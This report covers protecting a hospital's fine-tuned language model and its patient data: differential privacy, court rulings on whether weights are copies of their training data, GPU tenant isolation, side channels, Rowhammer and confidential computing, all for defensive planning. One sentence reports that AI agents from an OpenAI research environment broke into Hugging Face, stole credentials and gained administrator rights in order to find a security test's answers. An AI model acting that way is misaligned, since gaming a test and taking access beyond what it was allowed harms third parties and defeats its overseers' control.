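These are worst-case limits, and actual leakage may be much lower. Google's team tried to extract about 1 million training samples from VaultGemma by giving it 50 tokens from each and checking whether its next 50 matched the sample. They detected no memorization, even when they counted matches with up to 10% of the text changed. The same test found some memorization in every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy.

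The privacy came with a considerable loss of quality. The first three rows below are from Google's tests, and the last is from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which scored the factual accuracy of the models' answers.

| Test (%) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
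| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Factual accuracy on science topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Google's team says VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is due to Gemma 3's newer design and training recipe rather than to privacy. On questions about AI, VaultGemma's factual accuracy was 43.2%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-2.

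The hospital needs differential privacy only for the adapter, because the base model wasn't trained on its notes. Google's team warns that this leaves the base model's training data unprotected, but that is a problem for the people in those data, not the hospital's patients. VaultGemma's scores don't show how much accuracy the hospital would lose on billing codes, so it would have to train the adapter with and without differential privacy and compare the results.

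### Rating weights against their training data

Differential privacy would justify lowering the adapter's confidentiality rating from high to moderate if the privacy unit is the patient and epsilon is around 2 or less. The guarantee also has to cover every adapter that the hospital trained on the notes and kept, including those from trial runs. Before lowering the rating, the hospital should plant test records in the training set and check that it can't extract them from the adapter. The notes and any gradients saved before the program added noise would stay at high.

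The differential privacy guarantee covers individual records, not facts that many records share. If thousands of notes reflect the hospital's confidential billing practices, the adapter can still reveal those practices. Differential privacy also does not reduce the loss from theft of weights that are valuable in themselves.

| Weights | Confidentiality compared with the training data | Reason |
|---|---|---|
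| Published base model | Not applicable, whatever the data | Anyone can already download and attack it |
| Adapter trained normally on the notes | The same | Few records, several passes, supervised answers |
| Adapter trained with patient-level differential privacy | One level lower | The effect of each patient has a known limit |
| Private base model trained on public text | Higher | The text is free, but the weights are costly to produce |
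| Shared model trained on several hospitals' notes | The same as the most sensitive hospital's notes | Every tenant can send it requests |

Microsoft's rule is therefore too strict for a published model, right for the hospital's ordinary adapter, and too weak for a private base model trained on public text. For a private model trained on a very large set of confidential records, the rule is a cautious starting point, because stealing the weights exposes an unknown and probably small part of the records, while stealing the training set exposes all of them.

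An adapter's rating shouldn't fall when the hospital deletes the notes. The adapter may then be the last place where parts of them survive.

### Whether weights are legally a copy of the data

Regulators and courts have not settled whether weights count as a copy of the training data. In privacy law, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, so national regulators have to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant, given all the means reasonably likely to be used: that someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that someone obtains such data through queries, even unintentionally. The hospital's ordinary adapter would have trouble meeting this standard, so the hospital should treat it as patient data until tests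 support treating it differently.

Courts in London and Munich decided copyright cases a week apart in November 2025 and reached opposite results. The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. The High Court in London held that the model's weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy", as quoted by Mondaq. The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, against OpenAI. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the court treated the memorization of song lyrics in the model as reproduction. An exception for text and data mining covered the copies made to prepare the training data, but not the training of the model itself. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it made no difference to the court that the model stores lyrics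 as probability values rather than as a plain copy.

The two courts heard different arguments. The Munich judges were convinced that OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics. In London, Getty argued that Stable Diffusion could be an "infringing copy" without containing one. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, Getty never argued that the model stored copies of the company's pictures. The London ruling is therefore weak evidence about a model from which someone has extracted long passages.

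The Munich court repeated its view in July 2026, when it ruled largely against the AI music company Suno, as Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *KI und Urheberrechte* reported. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also loses some detail but is still a copy.

Neither of the 2025 rulings is final. OpenAI announced an appeal against the Munich judgment, which the law firm Härting noted was not yet binding. In December 2025, Getty got permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" (Tobitt, 2025). It took that question to the Court of Appeal in the week of November 9, 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

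A developer could be liable for a model's answers whatever the courts decide about its weights. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reported in November 2026 that an adviser to the EU's highest court had suggested Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright.

An operator that copies a model to a data center in another country to speed up its answers may change which law applies to it. The Munich order against OpenAI covers storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. In the Getty case, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the weights entered the UK only with the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion, because the web version ran on servers abroad. The inventory should therefore list the country of every copy of the weights, including backups.

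## Separating tenants on shared machines

Once the hospital has listed and rated its assets, it can decide which of them may share hardware with another tenant's programs. Stronger isolation usually means paying for hardware that sits idle. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of how cloud companies run language models, explains that packing tenants closely onto GPUs spreads the high cost of the chips, but the tenants can slow one another down, and a fault in one part of a chip can silently corrupt several tenants' work.

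### Seven boundaries compared

The boundaries run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Boundary | What tenants still share | What an attacker has to get past | Idle hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namespace | Control software, machines, network | Access rules | Almost none |
| Container | The machine's kernel and GPU driver | The kernel, the driver or the container tools | Almost none |
| Virtual machine | Hypervisor, processor, network card | The hypervisor | Memory set aside for each virtual machine |
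| GPU partition | Some parts of the chip, often the driver | The chip's partitioning, or the container or virtual machine around the program | The unused part of each fixed slice |
| Whole GPU | The server and the links between its GPUs | The container or virtual machine | The GPU, whenever its tenant is inactive |
| Whole server | Networks, storage, firmware from earlier tenants | Network rules, storage permissions or firmware | Often eight GPUs at a time |
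| Separate cluster | The building and the operator's staff and tools | The operator's accounts, or the building's doors | Spare machines and peak capacity for one tenant |

A namespace is a named section of a Kubernetes cluster. It limits which objects a tenant can list or change, but all namespaces in the cluster share one control plane, the programs that decide what runs where. According to *Workload Isolation*, NVIDIA's guidance for cloud operators, tenants must not share a control plane that accepts their commands. Several control planes can still run on one physical server if each has its own virtual machine.

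Containers start faster than virtual machines and more of them fit on a server, but they share one kernel. In *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines*, Gurramkonda, Malla and colleagues (2026) consider running containers inside hardened virtual machines to often be a practical balance. An attacker then has to find a flaw in each layer.

The table isn't a strict ranking, because a GPU partition divides the graphics chip, while a virtual machine separates programs on the main processor. A tenant with its own partition still needs a container or virtual machine to isolate its programs, and if that isolation is weak, the partition loses much of its benefit.

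Operators can also share a GPU without partitioning it. With time-sharing, tenants' programs take turns on the whole chip. With NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, they run at the same time under software control. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) contrasts this with hardware partitions, which physically separate computing units and memory. *GPU-Virt-Bench* (2025) reports that two software sharing systems reduced an A100's performance by 18.5% and 9.2%. Both kept four tenants' memory separate in a test of normal operation, but that provides little evidence of how well they would withstand a determined attacker.

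A separate cluster removes other tenants from the machines. Lambda, a GPU cloud company, builds private clusters in which every server belongs to one customer. The operator still runs them, so a hospital that doesn't trust the operator also needs hardware protection, such as a trusted execution environment.

### The cost of idle hardware

The hospital's base model takes up 140 GB, so it needs at least two GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. That leaves 20 GB for KV caches, enough for about 15 long requests at once. If the model takes 10 seconds to code a note, the hospital's 500 notes a day need 5,000 seconds, or 83 minutes, and the two GPUs are idle for 94% of the day.

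Ten hospitals of this size would need 13.9 hours of computing a day. If the work were spread evenly, one copy of the model could serve them all.

| Arrangement for ten hospitals | GPUs | Share of GPU time in use |
|---|---|---|
| One shared copy of the model | 2 | 58% |
| Two GPUs for each hospital | 20 | 5.8% |
| An eight-GPU server for each hospital | 80 | 1.4% |

Partitions can't reduce this cost, because even a whole 80 GB GPU is too small for the model. They suit small models. A model with 3 billion parameters needs 6 GB for its weights, so it would fit in the smallest slice of an 80 GB GPU, which has about 10 GB. But a tenant that needs 11 GB has to take a larger slice and leave much of it unused.

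The shared copy is cheap, but none of the seven boundaries separates the hospitals that use it. One program holds the base model, every hospital's adapter and all the requests in progress. Only that program's code keeps the hospitals' adapters and requests apart, so a bug could send one hospital's note through another's adapter or return an answer to the wrong clerk.

Training is much cheaper to separate because the hospital can rent a whole server only when it trains its adapter, which might be four times a year for a few hours each time. NVIDIA tells operators to wipe the memory, erase the local drives and return all firmware to a known good state before the next tenant arrives. This cleaning is one reason whole servers cost more than virtual machines.

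### SemiAnalysis's tests of 25 providers

Strong boundaries are of little use if the operator sets them up badly. The research firm SemiAnalysis tested "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out GPUs, from April to July 2026. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes the results from 32 clusters at 25 providers.

The testers worked mostly from a customer's position. They compared the software on each cluster with the earliest versions that fix known flaws, and checked how the provider had set up its networks, storage and monitoring. They also interviewed providers and their customers. They looked only for flaws that were already public, some of which had been public for more than three years, and gave providers time to fix them before publishing their findings.

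| Shared part | What the testers found |
|---|---|
| Containers | Outdated software that let a program break out |
| Internet-facing network | No separate virtual network for each tenant |
| Fabric, the fast network between GPU servers | Missing or wrong security keys |
| Storage | Servers that didn't properly check who could use a volume, and customers who could reach the network underneath |
| Management network | Tenants with access to the controllers that operate the servers |
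| Monitoring | A key that could read every tenant's data |

**Monitoring data.** One provider's dashboard showed the testers a machine that belonged to another customer. The provider corrected the display, but the dashboard still fetched its data with a key that could read every customer's logs and measurements. Those customers included banks, telecom companies, research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The testers could see project names, how much storage each directory used, how busy each GPU was and how many requests some models received. They don't report reading anyone's training records this way. But a project name alone might reveal a hospital's unannounced study, and logs can contain much more than their owners intended.

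Servers on InfiniBand, a type of network common in GPU clusters, can detect each other only if they belong to the same partition. One provider had put the testers' servers in a new partition but left the default one open. The testers could list 532 hostnames and endpoints, including other customers', and did not probe further. This test probably dates from November 2025, because the provider's marketing staff later asked SemiAnalysis to remove or reword a sentence about visible endpoints in an earlier article. SemiAnalysis refused. On another cluster, the testers could detect 80 machines, but their own four couldn't reach one another.

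**Code execution across tenants.** The most serious case was at a provider that used vCluster, software that gives each tenant its own Kubernetes control plane. Tenants' programs still ran on the same machines. Software across the cluster was more than two years out of date, the provider hadn't properly enforced its rules for blocking traffic between tenants, and the program that manages each machine was reachable from the internet. The testers identified three possible ways to attack another tenant. They built one of these attacks in an afternoon and used it to run code in a second tenant that the provider had set up for them.

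One of the real tenants on that platform sold answers from open models to the public. An attacker could have read its customers' prompts and changed the responses. The provider fixed the problems after several months of reminders, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following its instructions.

Some providers use network cards that contain a small computer with its own operating system, which enforces the rules separating tenants' networks. By default, NVIDIA's BlueField cards trust the administrator of the server they sit in, who on a rented server is often the tenant. Nanos and colleagues checked only a handful of providers and found at least one host where a tenant could reach the card. Reinstalling the server's software leaves the card's software unchanged, so a tenant's changes to the card could still be there when the next customer arrives.

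SemiAnalysis sells research and rates these same providers, so it benefits from attention to their failings. It leaves most of the providers unnamed, so a hospital can't look up its own. The article describes cases without counting how many of the 32 clusters had each fault, so it is good evidence that these failures happen on commercial platforms but can't show how common they are.

The maker of vCluster accepted the findings and blamed the provider's setup. According to its article *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026), the provider had put different tenants on shared machines, although the documentation tells operators to use private ones when they need strong isolation. The company recommends shared machines only for teams inside one organization. It has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells products for running private machines,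 but SemiAnalysis had also reported that the provider ignored the instructions. Both companies agree that a separate control plane does not stop a program from breaking out of its container on a machine that two tenants share.

NVIDIA's *Performance Requirements* recommends placing the control machines and the machines that run tenants' work in separate private networks. With the provider's permission, the hospital can check part of this separation itself by trying to reach addresses outside its own network.

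### Escapes from containers and virtual machines

The container escapes in SemiAnalysis's tests used a flaw in NVIDIA's software for giving containers access to GPUs. The flaw let a specially prepared container image run code with administrator rights on the host machine. NVIDIA had fixed it in 2025, but several providers were still running the old version in 2026. In these cases the host was a virtual machine, which separated the testers from the physical server and other tenants. They didn't try to break out of the virtual machine.

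In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI research environment broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, to find the answers to a security test. Nanos and colleagues report that the agents stole credentials from a program that processes datasets, and that two days after the attack began they had administrator rights over several Kubernetes clusters. The cluster they attacked had no rule to reject containers that request special access to their host machine.

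Virtual machines have flaws as well. University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw* describes a bug that had been in KVM, the Linux kernel's hypervisor, for 16 years. It let an administrator of one virtual machine take over the physical host and every other virtual machine on it. The Hacker News (2026) reported another KVM escape, Zapscape, in August. Both attacks require nested virtualization, which lets a customer run virtual machines inside a virtual machine. The hospital doesn't need that feature to train or serve a model, so it can ask for a host where the operator has turned it off for everyone.

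Old bugs like these are a good reason to value fast updates as much as a strong boundary between tenants. Only a handful of the providers SemiAnalysis tested had an automatic system for tracking security notices, and most of the others updated monthly or less often.

### Leaks between GPU partitions

A tenant on one GPU partition can detect some activity on another, even though each partition has its own path through cache and memory. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, October 2026) reports this on the GH200, which joins a processor and a GPU in one module. The module moves frequently used data from the processor's memory to the GPU's, and the partitions share the counters and driver that control these moves. When one tenant is busy, another tenant's data take measurably longer to move.

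The researchers could use these delays to identify which of 20 language models a neighbor was running, with about 94% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72% when they trained their classifier on one provider's machines and tested it on another's. They could also estimate how many tokens one small model processed to within 4.6 on average, provided it handled one request at a time. They could even recognize programs that ran only on the main processor.

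NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it doesn't consider the leak a security issue. It called the leak coarse and said that untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. The researchers answered that their attack doesn't need tenants to share NVLink. Calling the leak coarse is fair so far, because the researchers recovered neither text nor weights.

Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Behind Bars*, found a different leak on the H100 and H200, which are common in data centers. They too identified the model about 94% of the time, and they got the exact length of 97.4% of answers that were 30 to 100 tokens long. Their attack on language models didn't work on the older A100 and A30. It is also much less precise when a server handles several requests together, as busy servers normally do.

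A hospital that returns short billing codes loses little if a neighbor learns the length of its answers. The neighbor might still learn which model the hospital runs and when it is busy. The leak matters more if malicious code gets into the hospital's own partition, perhaps in a downloaded software package. That code could signal to a neighbor by deliberately filling up the counters that the partitions share, even if the network blocks every connection. Nazaraliyev and colleagues sent about 8,500 bits per second this way. At that rate, copying the hospital's assets would take:

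| Asset | Size | Time at 8,500 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| One long note | 16 kB | 15 seconds |
| The hospital's adapter | 66 MB | 17 hours |
| The base model | 140 GB | More than 4 years |

Giving each tenant a whole GPU doesn't rule this out if the GPUs are in the same server. *NVBleed* (2025) reports signaling between GPUs over NVLink at about 70,000 bits per second on older P100 and V100 systems, which would cut the time to send the adapter to about two hours. Jin, Guo and Zhang showed that when two virtual machines share a GPU, one could identify the web pages that users of the other were visiting.

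### Altering another tenant's data in GPU memory

Rowhammer attacks primarily threaten integrity. Computer memory stores bits as small electrical charges in rows of cells. A program that accesses some rows rapidly enough can disturb the charge in nearby rows and change bits that belong to someone else. Researchers had known for years that this was possible in ordinary memory before a team at the University of Toronto showed that it also works on discrete graphics cards.

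*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) changed only eight bits on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, but changing a single bit in a model's weights could reduce the accuracy of image classifiers by 56 to 80%. The hospital's hash check on the weights file would not catch this, because the server checks the file before loading it and the bit changes afterwards in memory.

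A year later, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) showed that the same weakness also threatens confidentiality. The researchers' program changed the tables that record which GPU memory belongs to which program. It could then read and write other programs' GPU memory, including secret encryption keys and a language model's weights, and it later took control of the whole host.

Both attacks assumed that error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC on these cards stores one check byte for every 16 bytes of data, which is enough data for eight 2-byte weights. It can repair one changed bit and detect two, but three can leave wrong data undetected. NVIDIA recommended turning ECC on, but some cloud providers leave it off because it can slow a card by up to 10% and uses about 6% of the card's memory.

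In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) overcame this defense by changing far more bits, between about 72,000 and 377,000 per gigabyte with ECC off. On an A6000 with ECC on, they caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error stops every program on the card until someone resets the card. After about four days of searching for suitable memory locations, they could take control of the host in under two minutes.

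| Attack | Cards and memory tested | ECC | Sharing mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000, GDDR6 | Off | Time-sharing |
| GPUBreach | A6000, GDDR6 | Off | Time-sharing |
| GPUThor, counting changed bits | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000, all GDDR6 | Off | No other tenant's data involved |
| GPUThor, taking control of the host | A6000, GDDR6 | On | One tenant on the machine |

Many workstation cards use GDDR6 memory, while larger data center GPUs, such as the A100 and H100, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). GPUThor changed no bits on an A30 with HBM2, an RTX 4090 with GDDR6X or several other GDDR6 cards, including the A10 and L4. It tested only 1 GB of memory on each card, and a different access pattern might succeed. It didn't test the A100 or H100, and none of the three studies attacked one GPU partition from another. Partitions have separate memory channels, which should make such an attack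 harder.

NVIDIA published new advice on August 21, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. As summarized by OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for research institutions, the advice is to restrict which parts of host memory the GPU can reach, use data center products where security matters most, and review who shares each GPU, as well as keeping ECC on. A driver update can't fix the problem by itself. The researchers planned to release their attack code on November 15, so operators should assume that attackers have it.

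### Choosing a boundary from the ratings

The evidence suggests that the hospital should consider separately what a neighboring tenant could learn and what it could change, then choose the stronger of the boundaries needed for each. It should use the highest rating of anything on the machine, because even a machine running a published base model holds confidential data once somebody sends the model a patient's note.

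| Highest rating | To protect confidentiality | To protect integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Low or not applicable | Containers in the tenant's own namespace | Containers, with a clean copy to restore |
| Moderate | Own virtual machine; a GPU partition is enough | Own virtual machine; ECC on and no time-sharing with other tenants |
| High | Own virtual machine with whole GPUs; a whole server for jobs that read an entire training set | As for moderate, on a GPU with HBM; regular tests on inputs with known answers |

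Every tenant with a moderate or high rating also needs its own control plane, network partition and storage permissions. The budget should cover these before whole GPUs. SemiAnalysis's testers took over another tenant through ordinary configuration mistakes, whereas leaks between GPU partitions have so far revealed only model names, activity and lengths, except when malicious code was already inside.

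The two columns can lead to different choices. If the hospital tests a published model on public data, it has nothing to hide from a neighbor, and a partition of an H100 would be enough. A time-shared A6000 would be a poor choice, because a neighbor could change the weights and ruin the results. For an archive of debugging logs, the choice depends on confidentiality, so any program that reads the archive needs the boundary for a high rating.

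The hospital's training job should get a whole server for the few hours it runs, since another tenant that broke out of its isolation on a shared server could expose 100,000 notes. Serving is harder to fit into the rule because requests, predictions and the adapter all rate high for confidentiality, which rules out the single shared copy that made ten hospitals so cheap to serve.

The hospitals could take turns instead. If each sends its notes in one daily batch, ten batches of 83 minutes fit on the same two GPUs, with about an hour between hospitals to wipe the memory and load the next adapter. Clerks would get their billing codes up to a day later, which the hospital can accept because its availability rating is only moderate. If a service had to answer immediately, each hospital would need its own two GPUs or would have to trust the serving program to keep its patients' notes separate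 from those of the other hospitals.

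## Hiding data and weights from the platform operator

Taking turns on the same GPUs keeps ten hospitals' notes separate, but the operator can still read all of them. Encryption at rest doesn't protect notes and weights while they are in memory. Confidential computing does, by running the serving program in a trusted execution environment, which the operator can start and stop but shouldn't be able to read.

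### From start-up to the first decrypted note

On current servers, the protected area is usually a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. Intel provides this through TDX and AMD through SEV-SNP. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that each confidential virtual machine has its own temporary key, and the processor encrypts the machine's data on the way to memory. The hypervisor can read only the encrypted version.

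A GPU can't read that encrypted memory, and it has to compute on unencrypted numbers. NVIDIA therefore extends the protected area to the GPU. It has done this since its Hopper chips, such as the H100, and continues to with Blackwell and Rubin, according to Red Hat (2026). The driver in the virtual machine and a small processor on the GPU agree on a secret and use it to derive keys that encrypt the data they exchange. A firewall on the GPU blocks outside access to a protected region of its memory. The virtual machine holds the notes and weights before they reach the GPU and also controls the GPU's settings, so anyone who breaks into it can get everything.

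Researchers disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their own memory. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, write that the H100 leaves its memory unencrypted and that Blackwell fixes this. *CloakLM* (2026) describes the memory as unencrypted on both generations. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, agree with *CloakLM*, and their tests on a Blackwell B300 showed almost no slowdown in computation. The hospital should assume that only the firewall protects weights in GPU memory.

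The hardware protects the data only if their owner withholds the keys until the right program is running. The sequence below combines the designs of Pattern Labs and Anthropic and of Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*:

1. The owner of the data or weights encrypts them and gives a key service a policy that lists the acceptable programs and hardware.
2. The operator starts the confidential virtual machine. The hardware measures the firmware by computing its hash, and the firmware then measures the operating system.
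3. The virtual machine sends the GPU a random number. The GPU returns a signed report with that number in it, so nobody can substitute an old report. Software in the virtual machine checks the signature and compares the GPU's measurements with NVIDIA's reference values.
4. The virtual machine sends the CPU and GPU reports to the key service, along with a new public key.
5. The key service checks the reports against the policy. If they match, it encrypts the data key with the public key, so that only this virtual machine can unlock it.
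6. The program decrypts the notes or weights inside the virtual machine and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted link.

A cluster administrator may be able to get around these steps without attacking the hardware. Kubernetes has a command that opens a session inside a running container. Schambach and colleagues point out that this command also works in a confidential virtual machine, where it gives the administrator full control. Their system measures the application separately, releases keys only to that application and turns off memory dumps. The hospital should ask whether the operator has blocked the command, because a valid hardware report doesn't rule out this kind of access.

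### Who has to check whom

The hospital, the owner of the base model and the operator each have something to lose. Pattern Labs and Anthropic designed a system that can protect requests, predictions and weights together, without any of the three having to trust the others. Applied to the hospital, it looks like this:

| Party | What it checks | What it does after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | That the approved program is running on genuine hardware | Sends encrypted notes and releases the adapter's key |
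| Owner of the base model | The same report, against its own policy | Releases the key to the base weights |
| Operator | That it is starting the approved program, and that the program can't leak customers' data | Connects the program to storage and to the network |

All three parties need to know what the approved program does, since a hash only identifies a file. The program should be a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets, so that everyone can read its source code. But whoever compiles it could add code that isn't in the published source. With a reproducible build, each party compiles the source separately and checks that it gets exactly the same file.

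Requests need to stay encrypted until they are inside the protected area. If the operator's web server decrypts the clerk's note before forwarding it, the operator can read the note even if the weights are hidden. The clerk's software should instead check the attestation report and encrypt the note with the public key in that report. The answer should likewise stay encrypted until it reaches the clerk's software.

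The key service can run in one of three places. The operator's own cloud key service is the easiest to use, but a thief who takes over the model owner's administrator account can edit the policy and decrypt the weights, and in principle the cloud company can too. Running the key service on the owner's own machine avoids this, but the owner then has to build it securely and check attestation reports correctly. The key service can also run inside the protected area, so that the key never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that this is hard to build if the area has no permanent storage.

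A key service on the hospital's own machine is probably the best choice for the adapter, because the hospital wants to exclude the operator. The hospital also has to remove old versions of the program from the policy. Otherwise an attacker could start a version with a known flaw, pass attestation and get the key.

### Apple's and Google's private services

Apple and Google use similar methods to answer requests from users' devices. In the Private Cloud Compute design that Apple published in 2024, the device encrypts a request to Apple servers whose software appears in a public log, and the servers delete the request after answering it. Google announced a competing service in 2025, and its *Private AI Compute* describes running Gemini models on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, protected by attestation and encryption. Google describes the security of its TPU machines as comparable to that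 of a typical trusted execution environment. It allows no administrative access to the programs running on these machines, which attest to one another before they exchange user data.

| Asset | Apple and Google | Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and predictions | Hidden from the company's staff | Hidden from the operator and the model owner |
| Base weights | The company owns the weights and runs the service | Hidden from the operator and the hospital |
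| Hospital's adapter | Not part of the service | Can be protected as a second set of weights |
| Training set | Not part of the service | Outside the design, which covers only serving |

The hospital can't model its whole plan on either service, because neither has to hide one company's weights from another company's machines. In an outside review of Google's service, NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days on parts including the architecture, the encrypted channels and the TPU platform. The review excluded the part that runs on AMD SEV-SNP.

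### What it costs to answer requests

Published measurements of the slowdown range from about 1% to 63%. Chrapek and colleagues lost 4 to 8% of throughput (tokens processed per second) when they ran Llama2 7B with the vLLM serving software on an H100 rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, lost much more on an H100 from Google Cloud, 15% and 17% for their two models. The paper gives these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower, confidential speed instead of the ordinary speed.

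In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared runs on one server with eight B200 GPUs, changing only the confidential computing setting. Turning it on reduced performance by about 1 to 3% with well-configured software and by 34 to 39% with a standard version of the SGLang serving software.

| Test | GPU | Model | Throughput lost |
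|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama2 7B | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral 7B and Qwen3 30B | 15% and 17% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | 35–63% |
| Yin and Wang, mostly default settings | One B300 | Several, 26 to 35 billion parameters | 13–27% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | One B200 | Qwen3 8B | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, well configured | Four or eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | 1.5% or about 3% |

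Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala, both confidential computing companies. They have an interest in low figures, though both pairs also published high ones and explained the cause.

In confidential mode, the GPU computes at nearly full speed, but communication between the CPU and the GPU is slower. The CPU has to send instructions to the GPU, and Asad and Grunseid found that each one took about 12 microseconds longer. In one of their tests, vLLM sent about 185 instructions for each step of generating text, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. A feature called CUDA graphs removes most of this delay by recording the instructions once and replaying them as a group. Larger batches also help, because more requests share the same delay. The performance loss that Schambach and colleagues measured fell from 63% with one request at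 a time to 35% with 64.

Serving software also normally saves time by copying finished tokens back to the CPU while the GPU starts the next step. In confidential mode, the copy delays the program instead. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker and, with other fixes, brought the performance loss on a single GPU below 1%. Yin and Wang turned off this overlap with one setting, which cut the loss for one model from 21% to 9%.

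The base model for the hospital's batches needs two 80 GB GPUs. This is awkward on H100s because the links between them are unencrypted, so either protected traffic has to go through the host or one tenant has to take the whole group of connected GPUs. A B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so the 140 GB model fits on one, with room for the caches of about 30 long requests. Avoiding traffic between GPUs especially suits the hospital, because long notes and short answers increase the performance loss when several GPUs share the work. On eight B200s, the loss rose to 14% when answers were only 256 tokens long.

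If a daily batch still took 83 minutes on the new GPU, a 3% loss of throughput would extend it to 86 minutes and barely change the schedule for ten hospitals. A 39% loss would extend each batch to 137 minutes and leave about 7 minutes between hospitals.

That isn't enough time to reload the base model with standard software. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a model of about 63 GB into a confidential GPU, and 8.4 seconds with a loader they had tuned for the encrypted link. At those rates, the hospital's 140 GB would take more than 10 minutes or less than 20 seconds, so whether the shared schedule works depends on which software the operator uses.

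Small models may not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues measured performance losses under 10% for models that ran entirely on one protected Intel processor. For Llama2 7B with small batches, a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as the processor. The hospital's larger model is a poor candidate for running without a GPU. In the same tests, a 70-billion-parameter model was too large for one processor's memory, and protection reduced performance by 12 to 24% when models ran across two processors.

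### What it costs to train

Training on several GPUs adds more overhead because they constantly exchange intermediate results and gradients. Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10% less bandwidth for these exchanges and found that small transfers took about four times as long.

With the exchanges between GPUs encrypted, each training step of a 41-billion-parameter model on eight B200s took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, a slowdown of 13%. The slowdown was 11% for a model of about 43 billion parameters that uses only part of its network for each token. Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 raised the first model's slowdown to 24%, because the computation got shorter but the encrypted exchanges didn't shrink with it. Better serving software won't remove this slowdown, since it comes from the links between GPUs.

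A three-hour job to train the hospital's adapter might therefore take 20 to 25 minutes longer. The delay is worth accepting because the hospital trains only four times a year and the job reads all 100,000 notes.

A tenant that uses several GPUs must also trust how the operator sets up the network between them. On a B300 server, the operator's software divides this network into groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. Yin and Wang found that a tenant could check its GPUs and the health of their connections, but not the program that set up the group or the routing tables that direct its traffic.

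### How TEE.fail forged attestation

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed in October 2025 that someone with physical access to one server could produce false attestation reports for others. The researchers built a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted data passing through. It cost under $1,000, while earlier work had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000. The attack also needs control of the server's operating system, and an insider at the operator might have both that control and physical access.

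The attack exploits a weakness in these processors' memory encryption, which always produces the same result for the same data at the same address. The researchers could therefore build a dictionary of encrypted values without knowing the memory key. On a server that was fully up to date by Intel's standards, they watched Intel's own protected program create a signature, looked up the values it read and worked out its secret signing key. With the key, they could sign reports that described an unprotected program as a confidential virtual machine.

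NVIDIA's system relies on the CPU's confidential virtual machine, SecurityWeek reported, so Chuang and colleagues didn't need to break the GPU. Once they could forge the CPU's report, they presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. They then ran a language model's web interface without protection, and it still passed NVIDIA's attestation. In the hospital's case, the key service would accept both reports as valid and send the adapter's key to a machine whose administrator could read everything.

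They also extracted signing keys from a program in a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. These processors have a feature that hides the encrypted data from a hostile hypervisor, but not from someone who physically connects to the memory.

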